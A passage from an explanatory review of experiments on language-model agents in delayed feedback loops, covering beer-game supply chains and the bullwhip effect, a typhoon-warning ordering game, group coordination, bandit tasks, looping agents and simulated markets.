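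In 534 of the gate's 590 interventions, the specification lay exactly on a safety limit, so a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, the gate blocked the specification itself, and all 50 runs ended at the first decision. A designer who adds such a gate needs to leave some room between the target and the limit.

The error also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly an LLM chooses tokens. In 225 screening runs with a Nemotron model, the error was close to zero at temperatures up to 0.6, rose sharply at 0.8, and became unstable at 1.0 unless the model reasoned before answering. At 0.3, the errors from ten runs matched to seven significant figures. DeepSeek ran at 1.0 with reasoning on, so randomness may partly explain why it held the specification poorly.

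In a repeat of the main test, Nemotron-3-Super was also worse than the coded controller at handling changes in the feed, though only by a factor of about two. It completed 33 of 800 runs that started from unusual conditions, too few to confirm the LLM's advantage there.

In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) control the ventilation of a dairy barn with several small LLM agents, each responsible for one quantity. In one version, fixed rules decide whose command prevails when two agents conflict, for example by always taking the lower of two values. These rules settle every conflict between limits predictably, whatever the models write. But if the agent whose command prevails keeps reversing its decision, the rules pass those reversals on to the fans.

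## Experiments with language models ordering stock under delay

Stock levels are harder to keep steady than the temperature of a room. Goods arrive long after the order, and each company's orders become its supplier's demand, so several delayed loops feed into one another. Researchers have observed people struggling with this for decades, so they can compare LLMs with people.

### The beer game

The beer game is a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Customers buy from the retailer, the retailer orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory, which makes the beer. Each week, every player decides how many cases to order. In a common version, a case in stock costs 0.50 a week and a case owed to a customer costs 1.00. The players can't talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and an order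 takes several weeks to arrive.

In the standard game, customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that. This increase usually causes swings in orders that grow from the retailer to the factory, a pattern called the bullwhip effect. The bullwhip ratio, which measures the effect, is the variance of a company's orders divided by the variance of customer demand. The effect persisted when Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, removed the usual business reasons for such swings and told every player how customer demand was distributed.

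Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, had traced the swings to the way people order. His rule can be written as

order = max(0, *F* + *k*·(*S*′ − *S* − *β*·*P*))

Here *F* is the player's forecast of incoming orders, *S* is the stock minus any backlog, and *S*′ is a target. *P* is the pipeline of goods ordered but not yet received, and *β* is the share of it that the player counts. As before, *k* is the gain. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) uses Sterman's average estimates to simulate human-like ordering. In these estimates, *k* is 0.26 and *β* is 0.34, so people count only about a third of the goods already on their way.

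In the simulation, customers buy between zero and eight units a day at random. With the human-like rule, the bullwhip ratio rises from 0.75 at the retailer to 3.76 at the factory. An order-up-to policy, which orders enough to bring stock plus everything already on order back to a fixed total, keeps the ratios between 1.06 and 1.19 and costs less than half as much.

### How an uncounted pipeline creates a swing

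Suppose a shop sells four cases a week and wants 12 in stock. Orders take three weeks to arrive, so eight cases are normally on their way when the shop orders again. In week 1, a customer buys six extra cases. Each order is four cases for next week's sales, plus the whole gap between target and actual stock (a gain of 1), minus whatever share the shop counts of the cases on order beyond the usual eight. Numbers in the table are rounded to whole cases.

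| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order, pipeline ignored | 10 | 10 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Stock, pipeline ignored | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 24 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Order, one third counted | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Stock, one third counted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Order, all counted | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
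| Stock, all counted | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A shop that ignores orders already on the way orders the missing six cases three times. Its stock doubles, so it orders nothing for five weeks and then runs short. Stock falls to 4 in week 12 and climbs to 28 in week 17. In the one-line model, this shop has a delay of two and a gain of 1, which is well above the stability limit of 0.618 for that delay. Counting orders on the way as well as stock on hand removes the swing, as the algebra of pending corrections predicts.

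Sterman's players had a lower gain of 0.26. With a four-week delivery delay, that gain makes the one-line model overshoot and then settle, even if the player ignores orders still in the pipeline. A supply chain is harder to steady than a single shop because each company's overshoot reaches the next company as a change in demand.

### Thirty runs of the same game

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced all four players with copies of one LLM. They ran the same 25-week game 30 times for each of three models, with identical customer demand and prompts.

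| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |

A company that tried GPT-5 mini once and saw an average result could pay more than twice as much in the next run.

Long and colleagues call the growth of this run-to-run variance "agent bullwhip". They take the 30 orders that a company placed in a given week, one from each run, and compute their variance. For Qwen-3 4B, this variance was small at the retailer, larger at the wholesaler and largest at the distributor and the factory. It also grew over the weeks within a company, because an odd order early in the game changes the stocks and backlogs that later prompts describe. The ordinary bullwhip ratio can fail to show this problem, since 30 identical runs could all have large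 swings.

A smaller experiment found the same sensitivity in newer models. In Amar (2026), *MANGO Arena*, small reasoning models run a four-company chain adapted from another classroom game. Amar repeated games with GPT-6 Luna using the same sequences of customer demand. In one sequence, the factory's bullwhip ratio was 6.9 in the first run and 113.4 in the second. The games included a fire at the most distant supplier, which appeared to multiply the factory's ratio by about six in the second run but to make almost no difference in the first. With only three demand sequences of 12 periods each, neither estimate is reliable.

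Part of the instability in Amar's first round came from the software, which recorded a failed model call as an order of zero. This falsely signaled to the supplier that demand had vanished, and it happened in 22 of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 288 decisions. Du and Chan's scheme instead keeps the previous choice when a call fails.

The models also ordered in bursts even when no calls failed. One GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units while customers bought about 12 a period. It ran its stock down and then reordered in bulk, like a thermostat switching a heater, although the game had no fixed charge per order to make bulk orders cheaper.

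### Variance from demand and variance from decisions

Long and colleagues split the variance of an order *q* into two parts, where *D* is the sequence of customer demand:

Var(*q*) = Var(E[*q* | *D*]) + E[Var(*q* | *D*)]

The first part, demand-driven variance, measures how much the average order changes with customer demand. The second, decision-driven variance, measures how much orders differ between runs with the same demand. Suppose two demand sequences are equally likely, and an agent orders 8 cases on average under one and 12 under the other, with a standard deviation of 3 between runs under each. The demand-driven variance is 4 and the decision-driven variance is 9, so the agent causes more than two thirds of the total variance of 13.

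To isolate the second part, Long and colleagues held customer demand at four cases a week for the whole game. Orders still differed substantially between runs, and the differences were again larger further up the chain and later in the game.

They also derive how both parts grow in a simplified chain. Every company there counts its whole pipeline, keeps a target of *n* weeks' forecast demand, and moves its forecast a fraction *a* of the way towards each new order. Each company then multiplies the variance it receives by a factor that averages at least

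*Γ* = 1 + 2*na* + 2*n*²*a*²/(2 − *a*)

When each agent's target covers four weeks of demand and its forecast adjusts slowly (*a* = 0.05), *Γ* is 1.44, and the factory's demand-driven variance is at least 4.3 times the variance of customer demand. If every agent's target also varies at random with variance ρ², the factory's decision-driven variance is at least 15ρ². The first company alone contributes 2ρ², because an agent that aims three cases too high this week orders three too many now and three too few next week.

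Smoother forecasts therefore help much more with changing demand than with erratic decisions. Counting orders that have not yet arrived is not enough either, since every company in this model already does so.

The formula also shows why one textbook rule can be much steadier than another. If the forecast never changes, *Γ* is 1, and Joo and colleagues' fixed target came close to passing demand on unchanged. Amar's textbook rule moved its forecast by 20% each period and amplified demand variance 5.8 times at the first company and 41 times at the last. So an LLM could look steady or erratic depending on which rule a researcher chose as the baseline.

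### Votes, budget caps and training

A common way to reduce the randomness of an LLM's answers is to ask it the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues did this with 10 samples for every order and then with 100. The orders still varied substantially between runs, and extreme orders persisted. Taking the median instead gave similar results.

They conclude that the cause is an ordering policy that overreacts to backlogs and neglects orders already in the pipeline, rather than random sampling. This can't be the whole explanation, because an agent that always made the same mistake would produce 30 identical bad games. Voting removes randomness only where one answer is clearly ahead. If a model orders 8 cases in 40% of samples and 16 in 38%, the winner among 100 samples is close to a coin toss. A loop that reacts too strongly for its delay then magnifies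 the difference between runs. Voting would have to remove nearly all such differences to make the runs alike.

Capping agents' spending worked better. In 20-week games, a fixed budget for each agent cut the average cost by 25% with GPT-5 mini, 39% with GPT-4o mini and 41% with Llama 4 Maverick. It saved only 3% with Qwen-3 4B, which had fewer costly swings to prevent. But in the longer game, a cap at twice the total customer demand cut that model's cost by 22%.

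Long and colleagues instead trained the model for the task. They ran groups of simulated games, compared their costs, and used RL to make the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. Experience from all four companies trained one shared model, but each copy was given only its own company's situation when ordering. The training demand was random and did not include the step from four to eight cases later used as the test.

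| Qwen-3 4B, 25-week game | Mean cost | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Highest cost in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| RL training | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

The cap reduced relative variation as much as training did, although training saved more money. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small further gain. However, setting a cap at twice the total demand requires knowing roughly what that demand will be.

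Training a separate model for each company on its own costs and experience made the chain perform worse than no training. Long and colleagues take this as evidence that agents need system-wide cost information during training. But their best shared model also learned from each company's own later costs, not the chain's total cost. The more obvious difference is that the shared model learned from all four positions in the chain, while each separate model learned from only one.

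### People and simple rules as yardsticks

Even with this variation, most of the newer models beat student teams at Georgia Tech. In the 20-week game, the best setup had an average cost of 652, which was 80% less than the students' 3,207. It combined a budget cap with a central agent that told every company what customers had bought that week. The main text gives the model in this setup as Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results list it as Qwen2.5 3B Instruct.

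A few very costly games raise the students' average. Compared with the median team's cost of 1,735, the saving is 62%, and the best team's cost was 695.5. The average also excludes one team whose cost reached 208,920. Among the remaining 11 teams, the standard deviation was about 93% of the mean, more than for any of the three models in the 25-week game. However, that figure measures variation between teams rather than across repeated games by the same team.

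Unlike Long and colleagues, Joo and colleagues compare their agents with a simple ordering rule, and they use newer models. In a 40-day game without disruption, the order-up-to policy cost 593, the human-like rule cost 1,284, and the costs of all four LLMs fell in between.

| Model running all four companies | Cost compared with the order-up-to policy |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 4% higher |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 16% higher |
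| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% higher |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77% higher |

None of these chains showed a bullwhip effect in normal conditions. Their average bullwhip ratios were below 1 at every company, so their orders varied less than customer demand did. The Opus and Sonnet chains had higher costs mainly because they held more stock. A low bullwhip ratio alone therefore doesn't show that an ordering policy is good.

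### A warning that may not come true

Joo and colleagues designed their game to test overreaction to uncertain news. An overseas factory supplies an importer through a port, the importer supplies a wholesaler, and the wholesaler supplies a retailer. On day 11, all four learn of a typhoon that has a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%, and on day 16 the port authority announces its decision. If the port closes, nothing passes through from day 17 to day 19. Orders take four days to arrive, so only what the importer orders on days 11 and 12 can get through before a closure.

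A three-day closure keeps about 12 units from the importer. In the benchmark, the importer uses the order-up-to policy but raises its target by the expected shortage, which is 6 units if the chance of a closure is 50% and 8.4 units if it is 70%. The reaction index is the number of extra units that a whole chain orders from day 11 to day 15, divided by the number of extra units that the benchmark chain orders over the same days.

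Joo and colleagues ran every chain both with and without the warning, using the same ten sequences of customer demand. The index below is for the case where the update raises the chance to 70%.

| Model | Reaction index | Rise in mean cost from the warning | Demand sequences on which the warning raised the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 |
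| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 |

The warning raised the mean cost of all four chains, but the increase was statistically significant only for Opus and Sonnet. Even when the port did close, no LLM chain benefited from the warning on average.

Acting on the warning could save little in any case. Across 1,000 demand sequences, the best benchmark prepared for only half of the expected shortage, and only at the importer. This saved 6.3 out of a cost of several hundred. Stocking up at every company in the benchmark chain never reduced the cost, because the retailer and the wholesaler drew goods out of the importer's stock just before the port closed. The agents using Sol, Opus and Sonnet stocked up at all four companies, although every prompt showed where the port was.

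Opus reacted most strongly, but Sonnet lost far more. Sonnet's agents placed only 27% of their extra orders on the two days when the stock could still arrive in time, compared with 38% to 51% for the other models. Sonnet's importer also kept ordering more while the port was closed, although none of those goods could arrive until it reopened. Simple policies that ordered the same amount of extra stock lost between 23 and 37 on the same demand sequences, so the size of Sonnet's reaction explains only a small part of its loss.

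Joo and colleagues estimated how the agents ordered by fitting a regression similar to Sterman's rule. Terra, Sol and Opus counted between 47% and 90% of the pipeline, more than people do. Sonnet counted 27% at the importer and 13% at the wholesaler, and its retailer and factory ordered more when more goods were already on their way. Sonnet's gain, its response to a gap in stock, was only 0.06 to 0.08, lower than the other models' or people's. A test that measured only gain would have rated Sonnet the most cautious of the four.

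The agents were also slow to undo their preparations. On the day the update lowered the chance of closure to 30%, the benchmark ordered 1.9 units less than normal, while Sol, Opus and Sonnet still ordered more than normal. Most of the surplus was already on its way, and orders could not be cancelled. In the 12 days after the port authority announced the port would stay open, the LLM chains held 1.3 to 3.8 times as much surplus stock as the benchmark.

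The experiment used one typhoon, one prompt wording and a low reasoning setting. Ten demand sequences are enough to detect a loss as large as Sonnet's, but not a small gain or loss. The software reused each model's recorded answers until the warning changed the prompt, so games with and without the warning started identically. After that, the models answered each prompt only once, so the results can't separate the effect of demand from run-to-run variance.

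### When agents share information

*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm* instead reports that its LLM agents quickly settled into rational, stable ordering. It also reports that sharing information greatly reduced the growth of order variance when agents were told to avoid risk.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, ran Croson and Donohue's game 32 times with each team of DeepSeek or GPT models. Orders swung more widely further up the supply chain, even though the agents knew the probability distribution of demand, and the agents undercounted stock they had ordered but not yet received. Showing them the other companies' stocks and backlogs cut the average variance of orders from 39 to 20 with DeepSeek-V3 and from 31 to 14 with GPT-5.

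How the LLM teams compare with people depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. Without shared information, the mean order variance was 8,434 in one human study and between 29 and 58 for the LLM teams. The medians were much closer, at about 20 for the people and between 12 and 23 for the LLMs. The typical agent was thus roughly as steady as the typical person, but none of the agents ordered as wildly as a few of the people did. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) reran nine business experiments with older models and found a similar pattern. The models often reproduced the direction of human biases but not the spread of human answers.

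Sharing information also helped in *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models. *AIM-Bench* compares the standard deviation of orders between neighbouring companies, so its figures are not bullwhip ratios in the sense used above. For Qwen-2.5, sharing information lowered two of these figures from 13.8 to 4.5 and from 23.1 to 10.7. GPT-4o's figures fell almost to zero, but only because its agents began copying their partners' orders, which keeps orders steady without matching them to customer demand.

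More information does not always help. Long and colleagues found that telling every company the current customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. Adding five weeks of history and an analysis of volatility helped GPT-4o mini further, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Telling agents how much stock was on order but not yet delivered brought little benefit and often made the swings larger. In theory this information should help, but the agent still has to subtract that amount from its order.

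When Jiang and colleagues replaced only the wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a more capable model, without sharing information between agents, that company's own cost fell but the chain's total cost rose. The stronger agent received only orders that the companies below it had distorted, and it responded to them in its own interest. Total cost was lowest when all four agents were upgraded and shared information.

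## Experiments on switching too often and switching too late

In the typhoon game, the LLM chains with the highest reaction indexes were also slow to undo their preparations. Two experiments from 2026 examine these faults separately, and their results seem to conflict. Language models changed their answers in almost every round of one experiment but kept making the same choice in the other.

### Groups that overshoot a target

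In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) had LLMs play Group Binary Search. Each player picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target between 51 and 100. Players can't talk or see each other's numbers. After each round, they all learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in half of the games also by how much. Games lasted up to 15 rounds and had 2 to 17 players. The researchers compared the LLM groups with human groups from a 2011 study.

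When players know the size of the error, the group's gain is the change in its total divided by the error it responded to. A gain of 1 removes the error in one round. Human groups averaged 0.77 and LLM groups 1.39. For models that reasoned step by step before answering, the table shows the gain and, in brackets, the share of games solved.

| Players | Groups of 2–3 | Groups of 4–7 | Groups of 10–17 |
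|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.59 (98%) | 1.05 (64%) | 0.66 (50%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.99 (98%) | 1.27 (80%) | 1.69 (30%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 1.02 (100%) | 1.21 (72%) | 1.46 (45%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.53 (77%) | 1.92 (12%) | 1.80 (0%) |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.86 (48%) | 1.87 (4%) | 1.63 (5%) |

In a loop without delay, swings die out at any gain below 2, so all of these groups should settle eventually. But at a gain of 1.92, one correction turns an error of 50 into −46, and after 14 corrections the total is still off by 16. The DeepSeek groups of up to seven players had gains closer to 1, and they solved at least as many games as people did.

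Because the players' gains add up, each player in a group of five should make only a fifth of the correction, but none of them knows what the others will do.

Copies of the same model often made similar or identical guesses, which can also make a group oscillate around the target. If two players' total is 1 short and both add 1, the total ends up 1 over. If both then subtract 1, it is 1 short again. This limit cycle ends only when one player moves and the other doesn't. It may explain why DeepSeek-V3's unsolved games in small groups ended only 1.2 away from the target on average when it answered without reasoning first. But identical guesses can't be the whole problem, because groups that mixed different models did even worse.

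In many LLM groups, nearly every player changed its number at the first opportunity. The share of players who switched sometimes fell later, but it stayed far above the human level. In large groups that knew the size of the error, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, so fewer corrections added up, but no LLM player ever did this. The game encourages some switching because it continues only while the total is wrong, and someone has to change their number to fix it.

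Maini and colleagues also used RL to reward a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason. The model went from almost never keeping its number to almost always keeping it. Groups often did best with versions of the model between these extremes, since a group can't correct its total if every model keeps its number.

### Early luck in a game with two choices

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two planets, X and Y, 100 times. Each visit brought either gold or nothing. The prompt listed every earlier visit and its result, and the model answered with a single token. Psychologists call this task a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine.

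In one version, each planet had a 25% chance of gold. People in an earlier study divided their choices about evenly between equal options, but in 90% to 97% of runs at a temperature of zero, each LLM made at least 80% of its visits to a single planet. The models switched planets after only 3% to 9% of unrewarded visits.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a standard model of learning from rewards. After each visit, the value *V* of the visited planet changes by

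*V* ← *V* + *A*·(*r* − *V*)

where *r* is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, and *A* is the learning rate. The value of the other planet stays the same. The probability of choosing X next is

1 / (1 + e^(−*τ*·(*V*(X) − *V*(Y))))

where *τ*, the inverse temperature, measures how consistently the agent chooses the planet with the higher value. At zero it chooses at random, and at very high values it always takes the better-looking planet. With equal planets, the fitted learning rates were between 0.09 and 0.22, and *τ* was almost exactly 5, the highest value that the fit allowed.

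Suppose both values start at zero, the learning rate *A* is 0.15, and the first visit to X brings gold, raising X's value to 0.15. Each later failure cuts that value by 15%, so after four failures it is still 0.08. Y remains at zero because the agent hasn't been there. An agent that always chose the higher value would never visit Y, however many times X failed. With a learning rate of 1, a single failure would have erased X's lead.

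The fitted parameters alone don't explain behaviour this rigid. With *τ* at 5, an agent would choose a planet with a value of 0.25 over an untried one only 78% of the time, so it would switch far more often than the LLMs did. Either the cap on *τ* was too low, or the models also tend to repeat their last choice regardless of its value. Wang and colleagues interpret the result as genuine determinism but recommend testing for a separate tendency to repeat choices.

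Such rigidity had little effect on rewards. When both planets were equally good, an agent's choice between them made no difference. In the other version, X had a 75% chance of gold and Y 25%. At their best settings, the models found gold 73 to 74 times, compared with an average of 75 for always choosing X. The models also tended to start with X, and Y was never the better planet. Because the chances stayed fixed throughout a run, the experiment shows a tendency that could lead to sticking, but it does not show an agent keeping a choice after the evidence has changed.

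Results are mixed when the evidence does change. In a card-sorting task in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the correct rule changed without notice, and every LLM except DeepSeek outperformed people. A failed match in that task is clear evidence that the current rule is wrong, whereas one empty visit to a planet is weak evidence. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur, a language model trained on human choices, in a bandit task whose better option changed halfway. In some runs, Centaur kept choosing the option that had been better before the change.

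### Sampling settings and model generation

Randomness in token choice doesn't explain the conflict. In the group game, changing the temperature between 0.2 and 1.0 made little difference. In the bandit, most models remained rigid even at 2.0. The exception was Gemini-2.5, which switched after 51% of its failures when the planets were unequal. Its finds fell from 74 to 50, about what random choice would produce.

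The models' age doesn't explain it either, because both experiments used models of similar age and both included a DeepSeek model. Newer models still differ widely on the same task. In Karim and Keon (2026), *Explore or Confirm?*, an agent has 60 noisy measurements to find the best protein variant in a simulated laboratory, and can use each one to test a new variant or re-test an old one. On the main test landscape, two hand-written rules that had to predict which variants would work used 24% and 38% of their measurements on re-tests.

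| Model | Share of measurements spent on re-tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% |

The models at the top of the table kept returning to old options, while Gemini 3.1 Pro often relied on a single lucky reading. All five models ended up with a worse variant than the simple rules did. Giving the three models that re-tested most a summary of all readings changed their share of re-tests by at most five percentage points, but giving them a list of ten untried variants cut it sharply. An agent may therefore stick with an option partly because it can't think of a good alternative. This can't explain the bandit results, because the prompt there named both planets.

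How much a model reasons may matter more than how old it is. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) asked people and LLMs to find which of four buttons was most likely to show red. Longer reasoning reduced losses from misjudging the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but reduced losses from choosing uninformative buttons by only 3.0. The bandit experiment used single-token answers, so it may exaggerate how badly a reasoning model would weigh its results. But reasoning doesn't always keep corrections moderate. In large groups, it raised DeepSeek-V3's gain from 0.52 to 1.69.

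### Numbers reveal changes that choices hide

The form of the answer also explains part of the conflict. Suppose an agent's confidence that X is the better option falls from 80% to 60%. Its answer drops by 20 points if it has to state its confidence, but it still picks X if it has to choose an option. An overreaction can therefore show up in an agent's stated confidence without changing its choice.

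In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicted the next number in a series whose average jumped from 300 to 700. The average of its predictions moved quickly to the new level, while their spread took longer to settle. This shows that a model can move away from an old level even when its prompt contains a thousand earlier numbers.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, measured both beliefs and choices. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a small batch of experiments in each of ten rounds and received results from real datasets on proteins, chemical reactions and materials. After each round, a separate LLM read the model's reasoning and estimated how likely the model thought it was that each component belonged to the best candidate.

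A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will change next, because if it could, it would have changed them already. The changes in the models' beliefs were partly predictable, since strong beliefs tended to weaken when new results arrived. The models were therefore overreacting to the data. Yet the same models kept choosing candidates unusually close to ones they had already tested, even though they said they intended to explore in 92% of their reasoning traces.

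However, some LLMs are also sluggish when they answer with numbers. In the typhoon game, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose how much to order but barely responded to gaps in its stock. The card-sorting results also show that LLMs can switch well between options. Whether an agent answers with a number or picks an option can affect how visible a fault is, but it doesn't determine which fault the agent has.

### Earlier actions in the prompt

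Akke and colleagues suspected that the list of past experiments in the prompt kept the models choosing candidates close to old ones. To test this, they gave agents a statistical tool that could suggest new candidates, then removed the list from some agents' prompts. The agents without the list chose uncertain candidates about as often as a standard statistical method designed to explore. Their performance improved on some datasets and declined on others, with no clear overall effect. Some of these changes may also have come from the tool, since these agents had no other source of data.

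Seeing its own earlier answer can make an agent less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then showed it another model's supposed advice and asked again. It changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see its first answer and in 32.5% when that answer was hidden. It also gave contrary advice more weight than Bayes' rule warranted.

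Both prompts contained all earlier answers, so a visible history can't by itself explain why the models switched in the group game but stuck with their choices in the bandit. The feedback shown with those answers may explain the difference. In the group game, every number except a winning one came with the message that the total was wrong, whereas some earlier choices in the bandit had earned gold.

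An agent may repeat an action even after it has been marked as a failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six very small models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, by inserting a failed software command and its error message into their prompts. Among four possible commands, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%. The command's text accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying what they saw. Replacing the command with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect.

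Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, seem to find the opposite. Their larger model, Qwen3-8B, immediately repeated its last command in 3.3% of samples when the prompt contained a record of it, and in 48.8% when it didn't. But the two experiments started from different commands. Gumaan inserted a command that the models would rarely have chosen, so seeing it made them more likely to choose it. Chen and colleagues used a command that the model had just chosen, so without a record of it, the model faced nearly the same situation and often made the same choice again. Gumaan saw this effect too when he deleted failed attempts, which made exact repeats 2.6 times as common.

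Even with its full history, Qwen3-8B repeated a command and got the same result at least once in 29% of tasks. When the software summarised older steps to save space, the share rose to 57%. The same change nearly tripled the share for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the actions that had eventually got it out of its own loops, which cut its share from 57% to 6%.

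These experiments suggest that an agent needs the information from its past actions but not necessarily the exact wording. Akke and colleagues' tool kept that information available after the list was gone, as did Gumaan's descriptions of failures, whereas deleting the record removes the information along with the wording.

Random errors in the observations can also break a loop. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), GPT-4o had to solve a simulated puzzle by moving four interlocking parts in the right order. When it received accurate reports of what each action had done, it solved the puzzle in 23% of trials and repeated some sequence of at least three actions in about 80%. When 40% of the reports were false, it succeeded almost three times as often, and loops were about a quarter less common.

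A yes-or-no report that is wrong 40% of the time is barely more informative than a coin toss, so a better understanding of the puzzle does not explain the agent's success. False reports probably made each prompt differ more from the last, which made the agent less likely to repeat the same action. This is a correlation from 30 trials per noise level with an old model, and it does not justify degrading a working sensor. But it shows that disrupting a fault can raise the success rate without improving control.

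Feedback also lowered the success of small models in Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*. Llama 3.1 8B had to reach a goal in an empty 16-by-16 grid. It succeeded in 98% of episodes when the prompt gave only the task and the current situation, but in none when the prompt also included the model's own summary of its strategy. Random moves succeeded 11% of the time. Doing worse than chance suggests the model was stuck repeating useless moves, although the researchers didn't measure repetition. The smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B was less affected, falling from 100% to 87%.

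### An experiment to separate the explanations

So far, each experiment has changed several things at once. A clearer test would give one model a series of noisy readings whose average starts at 30 and later changes to 70 without notice. In half of the runs, the model would estimate the current average after every reading. In the other half, it would say which of two machines was running, one that averages 30 or one that averages 70. Since the model's answers would not affect the readings, every run could use the same ones.

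The experimenter would include all readings in every prompt, and would either show the model's earlier answers, hide them, or replace them with answers from another run. Every combination would be repeated at two temperatures, with and without reasoning, on an older and a newer model. The experimenter would count the needless changes before the shift and the readings after it until the model responded, then compare both counts with a calculation based on Bayes' rule.

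If the form of the answer causes the switching errors, the model's estimates should jump around and its choices should stick whether or not it sees its earlier answers. If seeing those answers causes the errors, hiding them should make both estimates and choices stick less. Showing the model another run's answers would test whether it is committed to its own decisions or copies whatever its prompt contains. Guiomar and colleagues describe a single memory parameter that could be used to compare the results, ranging from giving early evidence too much weight to forgetting it too quickly.

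The experimenter could then close the loop by letting each answer change the quantity being measured, and add a sweep test for hysteresis. An agent that switched often when its answers had no effect might now make that quantity oscillate.

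## Simulated markets run by learning and language-model agents

A simulated market is a closed loop because the agents' trades move the price they react to, whereas the proposed experiment starts with the loop open. Unlike a thermostat's corrections, this feedback can amplify a change. For example, an agent that sells when a price falls pushes it down further.

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, gives a formula for the simplest case. Suppose bad news lowers a price by 1%, and each fall triggers enough selling to cause another fall κ times as large. The total fall is 1 + κ + κ² + … = 1/(1 − κ) percent, which is 2% when κ is 0.5 and 5% when κ is 0.8. If κ is 1 or more, the price keeps falling.

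An experimenter can measure the agents' effect on a simulated market by rerunning it with the same random events but without the agents, and comparing the two runs. This is impossible in a real market, but the simulation requires the experimenter to assume how strongly trades move prices and who trades on the other side.

### From recorded answers to a market

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first measured how three LLMs trade a single position. Each model received the same 108 market snapshots three times. A snapshot showed recent prices and a holding of 300 shares that had either just been bought or fallen 3% below its purchase price. Half of the snapshots also included an unsourced headline about an investigation into the company's accounts.

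| Model | Sold after the headline | Response to prices alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77% | Never traded |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | After a 6% fall, sold a losing position in 89% of cases |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | Often bought after falls, but sometimes sold a losing position |

The models that sold got rid of all or nearly all their shares at once.

Wang and Saxena turned these answers into probabilities and gave them to up to 800 simulated agents. The agents trade one stock, worth a constant $100, for a simulated hour. Each decides every four minutes, the time a published LLM trading system needed per decision. They trade against value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

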